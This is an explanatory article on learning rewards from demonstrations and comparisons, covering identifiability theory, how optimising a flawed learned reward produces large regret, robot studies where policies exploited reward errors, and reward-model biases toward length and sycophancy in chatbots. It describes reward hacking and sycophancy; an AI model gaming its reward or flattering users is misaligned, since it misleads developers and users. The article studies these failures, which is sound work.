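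Economists often deal with the gap by explicitly assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state, which leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as the observed behaviour can determine. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because if the assumed values are wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. In the carpet example, fixing b at 0 gives the right answer, but fixing a at 0 fits the behaviour equally well and produces a robot that gets no reward for saving time.

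### Constant, correlated and one-sided features

The carpet problem arises only when two features vary together. Examples can also fail to vary a feature, or show it only on one side of the value the teacher likes best. These gaps cause different errors, and more data of the same kind affects them differently.

In the wing where every route crosses ten units of carpet, b drops out of the calculation and the learner gets the time weight right. The carpet weight stays at its prior mean, usually zero, which happens to be correct for this teacher. If the teacher disliked carpet, the robot would miss that preference but still get the time weight right. With correlated features, both weights are wrong. The carpet weight is nonzero when it should be zero, and the time weight is half what it should be.

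A spurious preference is harder to spot when the examples cover only one side of the teacher's ideal value. Suppose the teacher likes the robot to travel at 1.5 metres per second, and her true reward for a speed v is −(v − 1.5)². The only robot she has used can't go faster than 1.2, so when she compares a run at 0.5 with a run at 1.2, she tends to prefer the faster one. A learner that uses speed as a feature gives it a weight of 1.3 per metre per second, which reproduces those comparisons exactly. On a robot that can reach 3 metres per second, the learned reward is 2.3 points higher at top speed than at 1.2, although the teacher's true reward is 2.2 points lower.

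Here more comparisons make the learner more certain of the weight, but the missing information is about the shape of the reward. A learner restricted to straight lines cannot represent uncertainty about that shape, so its posterior doesn't show that anything is missing. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature would let it represent a preferred speed. But if the speeds in the examples are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.2, speed and its square have a correlation of 0.99, so the learner now has the same problem as with the carpet. This is still an improvement, since a wide posterior at least shows that something is missing.

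### What unlimited data would settle

The teacher's building is an easy case to diagnose because it has only two weights. For a general reward, researchers ask what an unlimited amount of a given kind of evidence would determine about the reward, a question they call identifiability.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate note that this result assumes the observed policy is optimal and the reward depends only on the current state. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition such a reward function must meet. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the teacher takes, so it cancels when her actions are compared. Her action must therefore lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

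This is a list of inequalities, and a constant reward satisfies all of them with equality. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the old building provides only the inequality a + b ≥ 0, which half of all possible pairs of weights satisfy. If the reward may also depend on actions, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes another degenerate solution, which gives a positive reward of any size to whatever action the teacher takes and zero to every other action.

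Cao and colleagues then study a teacher who chooses noisily, in the manner of the exponential model. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a learner that knows exactly how the world responds to actions, how much the teacher discounts later rewards, how noisy she is, and how often she takes every action in every state. Even then, the reward isn't unique. We can assign any value v(s) we like to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

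f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the next states)

Here λ is the amount of noise, π(a|s) is the probability that the teacher takes action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor.

In a building with 100 junctions and 4 possible moves at each, the reward has 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent ones, because the probabilities at each junction must sum to one. The other 100 are the free values v. The policy doesn't determine these because a move can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the teacher's choices show only the sum of the two.

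A second environment can supply the missing numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently, then at most one reward fits both, up to an added constant. In the example with 100 junctions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown values. The equations must differ enough to determine those values. In practice they need to differ by more than the minimum, because real policies are estimates, and if the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimates can become large errors in the reward.

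Whether a second building is enough to correct the delivery robot's reward depends on the building. The theorem treats the reward as a table with one number for each action in each state. Suppose that in both buildings every step that takes a minute also crosses one unit of carpet. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same number for every step, so the learner could recover the whole table without determining whether carpet matters. The two sets of weights give different numbers only for steps that neither building contains, such as a minute on a bare floor. Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features doesn't significantly change the problem they consider. That is fair for recovering a reward on known states, but their theorem isn't enough for a robot that has to score a new combination of features.

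Skalse and colleagues extend the analysis to other kinds of evidence and let the reward also depend on the next state. For each kind, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the evidence exactly the same. In the table below, a fragment is any part of a trajectory, down to a single step.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, with all its tied actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
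| A noisy policy | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of a random step |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards on unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards on impossible steps; a change of scale, and in some environments more |

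Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones, which show only the order of the options. If a teacher makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, we can use the frequency of mistakes to infer how far apart the options are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

The entry for noisy comparisons of fragments assumes that the teacher judges every possible pair of fragments many times. Under that assumption, comparisons remove nearly all ambiguity. The delivery teacher has repeatedly judged only one kind of pair, so the theorem doesn't apply to her robot.

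### Ambiguity that appears only in a new environment

Some ambiguity never matters, such as the overall scale of the reward, or a constant added to it in a task that goes on indefinitely. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. Ignoring the discount, the robot might gain 5 points whenever it enters the atrium and lose 5 whenever it leaves. A trip through the atrium doesn't change its total reward, so the robot chooses the same routes as before, in this building or any other.

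The division of weight between minutes and carpet is harmless only in buildings like the old one, where extra minutes and extra carpet come in equal amounts. In any such building, every pair of weights with a + b = 1 ranks the routes identically. Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that, more generally, only some predictions about a changed environment are the same for every reward that fits the data.

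Even potential shaping can do harm if the learner attaches the points to the wrong thing. Suppose that turning left at the lift always leads to the atrium, and the learned reward gives the 5 points for the left turn instead of for arriving. This makes no difference until a builder reroutes the passage to a storeroom. The robot then still gets 5 points for turning left, but it never reaches the atrium, so it no longer loses 5 points on leaving it. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards built this way from the old transitions produce identical behaviour under those transitions but can produce different behaviour under new ones.

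Random outcomes can also hide errors in a learned reward. Suppose a door is open half the time, and the true reward for trying it is −2 whether or not it is open. A learned reward of 13 when the door is open and −17 when it is closed has the same average, so a policy gives no evidence against it. If the door in the next building is open nine times out of ten, the true average is still −2, but the learned average is +10, so the robot will seek out doors to try.

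The numbers 13 and −17 are arbitrary. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a step's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, its average reward in the new environment can be any number, even under a reward function that matches the true one perfectly in the old environment. If enough steps differ, a learner that relies on a policy has no guarantee about the new environment.

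The result requires a reward that can depend on how the step turns out. A learner that scores only the state and the action gives trying the door the same score whatever happens, so it can't make this mistake, although it can still make the mistakes with the carpet and the left turn. Comparing fragments would also help in principle, since the teacher could see an open door and a closed one and say which she prefers.

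### Keeping the whole set of rewards

If many rewards fit the evidence, a learner can keep all of them, a collection researchers call the feasible reward set. For the delivery robot with unlimited data, this set is the line a + b = 1. Some rewards on that line favour the carpeted corridor and others the bare one, and a learner that keeps them all can detect the conflict before the robot sets off.

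Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from several imperfect teachers. Each teacher comes with a declared limit, ε, on how far her behaviour falls short of the best possible, which they use instead of a model of her noise. The learner keeps exactly the rewards under which every teacher stays within her limit. Adding a teacher can remove rewards from the set but can't add any, and it removes none if she repeats an earlier teacher's behaviour with the same limit.

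They also give a condition under which a new teacher is certain to shrink the set. Her ε must be smaller than the share of her time she spends on state–action pairs that earlier teachers never visited, divided by the number of pairs they did visit. If they visited 50 pairs and she spends a tenth of her time elsewhere, her ε must be below 0.1/50 = 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards in the environment add up to one. This is a demanding standard, but a teacher who misses it may still shrink the set.

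A second, more encouraging theorem shows that, with suitable coverage, the learner can come close to the set of rewards consistent with an ideal teacher's behaviour, even if none of the teachers is close to ideal. Kim and colleagues also construct datasets on which two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings, keep a fixed error while the bound on their own method's error can be made arbitrarily small. Both theorems require accurate limits on how far each teacher falls short of ideal. If someone declares a careless teacher nearly perfect, the learner may discard the true reward.

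The feasible set also always contains the constant reward, because no teacher can exceed her limit under it. This is consistent with the recovery theorem, which guarantees only that the ideal teacher's behaviour is close to optimal under every reward left in the set. Under a constant reward, all behaviour is optimal, including the ideal teacher's. Kim and colleagues therefore need extra rules for choosing a reward from the set, which brings back the problem of the prior.

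Researchers generally don't agree on how to choose between rewards that explain the same behaviour, according to Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. For example, someone who walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. They study rewards that change over time, where the ambiguity is worse because it arises at every step. They use two priors to choose a reward. One selects the reward that changes least often. To find it, their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour within it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in a reasonable computing time. The other prior selects rewards that can be built from the fewest underlying features.

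Both are sensible assumptions for a task whose goals switch now and then, and Shehab and colleagues report rewards that transfer better than those from existing methods in several small grid environments. Neither would help with the carpet, because every point on the line a + b = 1 is a reward that never changes. Their second prior lets the learner construct its own features, and any unchanging reward can be represented with just one. By this measure, a feature that gives time and carpet a weight of one half each is as simple as time alone.

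## What happens when the wrong reward is optimised

The delivery robot that learned to avoid carpet loses only two minutes a trip because it chooses between just two corridors. A robot that can search through thousands of behaviours will tend to find the ones whose learned reward most exceeds their true value, and some of those may be far worse than a two-minute delay.

### How a small average error becomes a large loss

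Suppose the robot's learned reward is correct everywhere except on a loading ramp, which accounts for 1 per cent of the steps in the teacher's examples. A step on the ramp is really worth −4, but its learned reward is 6. Every other step is worth 5. The learned reward is 10 too high on 1 per cent of the steps, so its average error is only 0.1. But 6 is the highest learned reward available, so a robot that is free to go anywhere will drive onto the ramp and stay there. It then earns −4 per step when it could have earned 5. Researchers call this loss of 9 per step the regret, meaning the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one.

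If the learned reward had been 10 too low on the ramp, the average error would have been the same, but the robot would have avoided the ramp and lost nothing. Optimisation favours behaviour whose reward is overestimated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method (RLHF), makes the same argument about reward models fitted to people's comparisons. A model can be accurate on average over those comparisons and still cause large regret, because optimisation can concentrate on regions where the model greatly overestimates the reward.

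Developers often try to limit this by penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically and grows as one does things the other rarely does. With this penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(learned reward / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. If we treat each step as a separate choice and start from the frequencies in the examples, the ramp gives these results:

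| Penalty strength λ | Share of steps on the ramp | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 1% | 5.01 | 4.91 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 5.03 | 4.76 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 5.60 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 6.00 | −3.96 |

A strong penalty prevents most of the damage, but it would also prevent most of the improvement if the learned reward were right. In every row, the learned reward rises as the true reward falls, so someone who monitored only the learned reward would think training was going well.

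### When low error is enough

Low prediction error in a learned reward function does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point by citing *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which studied the gap between error and regret. A short derivation shows why, and also when low error would be enough.

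Write ε for the average size of the error over the examples. Write C for the largest factor by which any policy can make a kind of step more common than it is in the examples. For the ramp, C is 100, because the robot can raise the ramp's share of its steps from 1 per cent to all of them. No policy can then meet an average error above C·ε. At worst, the learned reward overrates the robot's chosen policy by that much and underrates the best policy by the same amount. So, if the robot finds the policy with the highest learned reward,

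regret per step ≤ 2·C·ε

With an error of 0.1, the bound is 20, although the regret can't exceed 10 here because this learned reward never underrates anything. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.005. If the rarest kind of step made up one in a million of the examples, the error would have to be below 0.0000005. A low enough error therefore always guarantees low regret if the examples include everything a policy might do, but that error may be far too small to measure. If the examples leave out some kind of step, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

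More recent theorems rely on coverage in a similar way. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) assumes good coverage of the features and a reward that is linear in them, and proves a bound on the policy's shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Four times as many examples would therefore halve the bound. The paper warns that relying on this guarantee where the linear assumption fails could lead people to underestimate the errors.

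*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that if the optimal policy uses a direction in feature space that the pool of data doesn't cover, no strategy for choosing which items to label can recover it from labels alone. The delivery robot has this problem in its new building, where more labels from the old building don't help.

Coverage also matters when the learner can't represent the true reward, as with the straight-line reward for speed. As the policy speeds up, the best-fitting line for its current behaviour changes, but the learner still uses the line fitted to the old data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about RLHF in general: it may not converge to the optimal policy even with unlimited reward data and training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward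 Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound on the policy's error in which the reward's error, including the part caused by this shift in the data, is a separate term from the error due to limited sampling.

Average error can also make a reward look worse than it is. If the learned reward is 10 too high for every route at night, the robot still chooses the right night route. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the average reward in each context before measuring the error, and bound the regret in terms of the remaining error. They also distinguish labelling more options in the same contexts from adding new contexts. Labelling more options reduces the noise within those contexts, but gives the learner no information about contexts it hasn't seen unless the reward has some structure that links them. They study one-step choices in contexts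 that arrive at random, so unlike the robot on the ramp, a policy can't steer itself into unfamiliar ones.

### Accurate rewards that produced bad policies

In a 2023 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tien and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm has to scratch a spot on a person's arm, which means touching the spot, moving the point of contact far enough between touches, and not pressing too hard.

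Each task came with a true reward function, and the researchers trained an expert policy on it. They then recorded the expert while a program replaced a share of its actions with random ones, from none to all in steps of 20 per cent. The true reward, rather than a human teacher, determined which of two recordings was better. The largest dataset contained every possible pair of 324 recordings, or 52,326 comparisons. The number of recordings is a better guide than the number of comparisons to how much behaviour the learner saw.

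The researchers trained a small neural network to learn a reward from these comparisons. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps. They also measured held-out accuracy, which is how often the learned reward predicted the right preference on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other recordings.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
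|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

These accuracies are close to those on the training data, which rules out ordinary overfitting. Poor policy training could still have explained the failures, so Tien and colleagues scored both policies with both rewards. In Itch Scratching, the learned reward gave 16.6 to the policy trained on it and 10.3 to the successful policy, while the true reward gave them −47 and 248. The two rewards also ranked the policies in opposite orders in the other two tasks. If the training algorithm had failed to find good behaviour, the learned reward would have scored the successful policy higher.

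### The spoon and the spinning arm

In Feeding, nearly all the recordings show the spoon approaching the patient's face from in front. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values for positions behind it. The true reward for position falls with the size of d, whatever its sign. As long as the spoon is in front, a reward of −d fits just as well:

| Spoon position | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, −d |
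|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The numbers are made up, but they illustrate the error Tien and colleagues found. The learned reward correctly ranked feeding above spilling the food, but gave the highest scores to moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This is the same one-sided coverage described earlier for the robot's speed, except that here a policy exploited it.

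In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast, even though the learned reward had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. Tien and colleagues calculated how the learned reward changed when each input changed slightly. It rose a little with joint speed, because speed had a weak positive correlation with true reward in the recordings. This error hardly affected the ranking at ordinary speeds, but training drove the arm to speeds so high that the error outweighed everything else. For example, if the learned reward rose by 0.05 for each unit of speed, speeds between 0 and 5 would change it by at most 0.25, while a speed of 200 would add 10.

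The Itch Scratching policy combined both kinds of error. The learned reward put too much weight on the movement of two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tip near the itch. The reward also did not distinguish signed distance from actual distance, as in Feeding.

### More data

To see whether more comparisons would help, the researchers repeated the experiment with 40 and 120 recordings, which give 780 and 7,140 pairs. Each cell shows held-out accuracy followed by the policy's success rate:

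| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.962 / 0.053 | 0.966 / 0.100 |
| Feeding | 0.891 / 0.057 | 0.960 / 0.437 | 0.976 / 0.603 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.869 / 0.000 | 0.918 / 0.003 | 0.928 / 0.013 |

Feeding clearly improved. In Reacher, success rose slightly and held-out accuracy went up, but the average true reward fell from −11.9 with the middle dataset to −42.7 with the largest. The same noisy expert produced all these datasets, so the larger ones added more examples of much the same behaviour. A fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft, also failed at every size.

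HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal has to run, was an exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again favoured a bad policy. With 7,140, it scored the policy trained on it and the successful policy about equally, and with 52,326, it scored the successful one far higher. The policy trained with 52,326 comparisons still did badly, but the cause was poor policy training, since the reward was roughly right. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a feature the network received directly. More data can therefore be enough when one visible feature determines nearly all of the true reward.

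### Distractors, noise and larger networks

A distractor is an input that doesn't affect the true reward, such as the speed of the joints in Reacher. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors from Reacher, performance improved drastically, and it got worse the more distractors they left in. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the learner's main error there was to extend a relevant feature, the distance to the mouth, in the wrong direction.

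They also tried four kinds of imperfect teacher: one who chose by the exponential model with β = 1, one who gave earlier rewards less weight, one who skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad, and one who gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. All four made the policies worse, and held-out accuracy didn't reliably show it. The β = 1 teacher and the one who skipped bad pairs produced rewards at least as accurate as those from a perfect teacher, but far worse policies. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 did worse than models that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 0.985. Adding more comparisons from the β = 1 teacher also seemed to do harm, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3 per cent.

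The results for network size were mixed. Only Feeding with the largest dataset improved steadily as the reward network grew. The earlier workshop paper by Tien, He and colleagues, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had concluded more strongly that learned rewards are highly sensitive to larger networks. The published study adds a comparison that suggests how a larger network could do harm. It measures how far each learned reward is from the true one, with zero meaning that they are equivalent, first on the training data and then on what the optimised policy did:

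| Reward network | Distance on the training data | Distance on the optimised policy's data |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, of 128 and 64 units | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 | 0.707 |

The larger network was closer to the true reward on the data a developer would normally check, but further from it on the policy's data. This is only one pair of networks, so it doesn't establish a general rule about size. But the rewards learned from noisy labels followed the same pattern. On the training data, they were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the policy's data they were further from it (0.164 against 0.130).

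### Hidden features

In another version of Feeding, the learner couldn't observe the food, although the simulated teacher's preferences depended on it. Success fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food either, so it was learning the reward, and not acting on it, that required the missing information. (The study doesn't explain why the fully informed learner scored 0.973 here and only 0.603 in the main experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

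Unlike the errors from noise and network size, the error from hiding the food showed up in the training data. On that data, the learned reward's distance from the true reward was 0.684 with the food hidden and 0.165 with it visible. A developer couldn't calculate this distance without knowing the true reward, but the difference suggests that missing features leave more evidence in the examples than spurious correlations do.

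In Itch Scratching, the network received every measurement needed to work out whether the robot had scratched properly, but the resulting policy still didn't scratch. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors didn't fix this. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network picked up simple correlations that held throughout a recording before it could learn a rule that combined several measurements.

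### Two repairs that failed and one that worked

Since the bad policies behaved unlike the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for the difference. They trained a second network to distinguish behaviour in the recordings from behaviour produced by the earlier policies, used it to estimate the KL divergence, and subtracted a multiple of that estimate from the learned reward. They tried four strengths, from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and the policies got even worse. The policy seems to have exploited errors in the second network, as it had exploited errors in the reward. In the ramp example, the penalty worked because we knew exactly how common each step was. Here a network estimated how common the behaviour was, and the researchers didn't update that network as the policy changed.

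Tien and colleagues' other repair was to collect new preferences about the policy's behaviour. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair among them and every pairing of a new trajectory with an original one, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. This should target the behaviour the reward overrates, but held-out accuracy stayed high and the policies stayed bad. They call this a preliminary exploration, and they did not establish whether longer training in each round would have helped.

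Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with repeated rounds of correction. They began with faulty hand-written rewards in four simulated tasks: pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, traffic control, and watering tomatoes on a small grid. In the traffic task, the reward was the cars' average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked a slip road to stop others from joining the motorway. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. It then uses all the comparisons so far to learn a correction, which it adds to the hand-written reward.

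A comparison doesn't determine how to correct the reward. If the teacher prefers the reference policy's traffic to the blocked slip road, the learner could raise the reward for the first or lower it for the second. The method favours lowering the second, and keeps the correction near zero where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly. It relaxes both rules over time in case they are wrong. Within the number of comparisons the researchers allowed, the method matched or beat every alternative they tried in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. Replacing these rules with an ordinary preference loss made the results worse and much less stable.

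This doesn't directly contradict Tien and colleagues, because the tasks and starting points are too different. Correcting a few errors in a hand-written reward requires much less learning than starting with a blank network. Most of the alternatives, which included rewards learned from scratch, improved and then deteriorated in several tasks as comparisons accumulated. The comparison with a reference policy and the limits on the correction both contributed to the success. But in the insulin task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. The preferences were again simulated.

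### Larger models and a real robot

The study by Tien and colleagues shows that a learned reward can pass the usual accuracy test and still produce a useless policy. It can't show how often this happens with human teachers, because its labels came from a known reward function, its tasks and networks were small, and its recordings were of an expert with random actions mixed in, which isn't how a person would teach. Later experiments used other tasks and models, so they test the general finding but don't repeat the original experiment.

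Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a spurious correlation into the training data. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube always had the same colour within a given task. In the picking task, a standard learned reward predicted 98 per cent of held-out preferences correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, close to guessing. In the pushing task, however, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent after the swap.

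Camera images made the problem worse. Accuracy in the pulling task fell from 100 to 5 per cent after the swap, which means the reward depended almost entirely on colour. The performance of policies trained with these rewards on the swapped cubes broadly matched the accuracy scores. Here too, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task only slightly improved the baseline methods that Hwang and colleagues tested.

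The paper's method adds a stated reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space the network uses to represent trajectories, and the learner must account for the preference through differences along that direction. With two training tasks, this raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 60 to 82 per cent, and with 2,000 comparisons per task it reached 91 per cent. A reason can separate size from colour when the comparisons alone can't. But a program generated every reason in the experiment, and all of them were correct, whereas a teacher with a blind spot might not be able to give the right reason.

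Luo and colleagues studied much larger reward models, including one called Robometer, which takes images of a robot at work and estimates the probability that it has succeeded. They used it to train a robot policy to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training, the policy succeeded on 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer by mistake on 14.1 per cent. The table shows how training with different rewards changed these rates, in percentage points:

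| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0 per cent after training with the simulator's record. Success improved under both, so someone who checked only the success rate would have thought Robometer was working. The problem was harder to spot than in Tien's tasks, where the policies failed so badly that anyone watching would have noticed.

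Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem. If we pick one success and one failure at random from the initial policy's attempts, Robometer gives the success a higher score 85 per cent of the time. If the failure is a wrong-drawer failure, it does so only 54 per cent of the time. The overall figure is still good because in most failures the policy barely moves any drawer, and Robometer gives those attempts low scores.

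Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same formula that described the robot on the ramp. An outcome becomes more common when its learned reward is higher than that of the outcomes it would replace. Wrong-drawer attempts could increase without outscoring successes because they scored far above the many attempts that achieved nothing. To test this, they predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a policy to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in the arrangement they picked and didn't rise in the other two.

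Luo and colleagues used this explanation to fix the reward. They re-rendered the images with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and scored those with Robometer instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix relies on the instruction to identify the right drawer, so it wouldn't help with the carpet, where nobody has told the delivery robot which of its two features to ignore.

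## Spurious preferences in the reward models that train chatbots

Chatbot developers also learn rewards from comparisons. They collect prompts, have a language model write two answers to each, and ask a person, usually called a rater, which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it until the Bradley–Terry formula gives high probabilities to the raters' choices. The raters are the teachers, and the features include traits such as length, layout and tone, which nobody has to list in advance.

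Developers then use the reward model on answers no rater has seen. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Another method, best-of-N, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest.

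Raters have blind spots for similar reasons to people who teach robots. Someone with two minutes to compare two answers about tax law can see which is longer and tidier, but may not find out which is right. The choice of prompts also affects which traits vary between answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares three collections of human feedback. Differences in bold and italic text were relevant to 60 per cent of comparisons from general chatbot arenas, where people vote on pairs of answers, but to only 2 per cent in PRISM, a collection that focuses on questions about values. A reward model fitted to PRISM alone would learn very little about formatting, just as the delivery robot learned nothing about carpet in the wing where every route had the same amount. The arena data has other gaps, because voters hardly favoured less harmful answers and, unlike raters in the other two collections,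 showed no preference for politeness.

### How length comes to predict the label

Suppose the longer of two answers wins 60 per cent of comparisons, because raters want complete answers and complete answers tend to be longer. A reward model that only counted words would predict the winner 60 per cent of the time. To match the raters' choices, it would score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

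Real reward models read the text, so they can score completeness directly. But they don't read it perfectly, and that is enough to leave some weight on length. Let q be the difference in quality between two answers, as the rater sees it, and ℓ the difference in length. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1 and give them a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the network's own estimate of q, written x, has an independent error as large as q itself. If everything is normally distributed, the best prediction of q is

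0.43·x + 0.29·ℓ

If x had no error, the weights would be 1 and 0.

Length and quality vary separately here, unlike minutes and carpet in the delivery teacher's building, so the data determines the weights. More comparisons of the same kind would only confirm the 0.29 weight on length, because length helps predict what raters choose. The weight becomes harmful when a chatbot trains on it, because the chatbot can add words without adding content.

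Training can also exaggerate the raters' habit. Take the reward model that only counts words, and a chatbot that gives a long answer half the time. With a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original chatbot, the formula used earlier for the loading ramp gives:

| Penalty strength λ | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

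When the penalty weight λ is 1, the chatbot gives long answers exactly as often as raters chose them. With a weaker penalty, it gives long answers nearly every time, even if raters only modestly preferred them.

### Changing one trait and watching the score

Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to a trait, or to something that usually comes with it, by rewriting an answer so that only the trait changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness, and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each trait, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the trait, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions in each pair were therefore rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three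 people judged each pair.

The four reward models were trained on the same public data, and the researchers counted some of the traits in 2,500 comparisons from it. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent.

In the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The gap was wider for other traits. The models chose the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs and people in 33.7 per cent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues count jargon among the models' biases, but a model whose scores were unaffected by jargon would choose it roughly half the time. These models seem instead to have failed to learn that people dislike it. The training data could explain that, because jargon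 was slightly more common in the preferred answers, perhaps because it often accompanies expertise. A model could not learn from those figures that people dislike jargon on its own.

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three raters on 39.4 per cent of pairs, partly because the raters disagreed with one another. The paper's measure of agreement counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds, so three people tossing coins would average 0.75. The raters scored 0.72 for length and 0.74 for sycophancy. The majority verdict on any single pair is therefore a weak standard, though it is fairly safe to say that people preferred the shorter versions on the whole.

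Using a language model as the rater doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, three commercial chatbots from 2024 and 2025 chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 per cent. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma choose between answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward fitted to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each named behaviour, gave sycophancy a positive weight.

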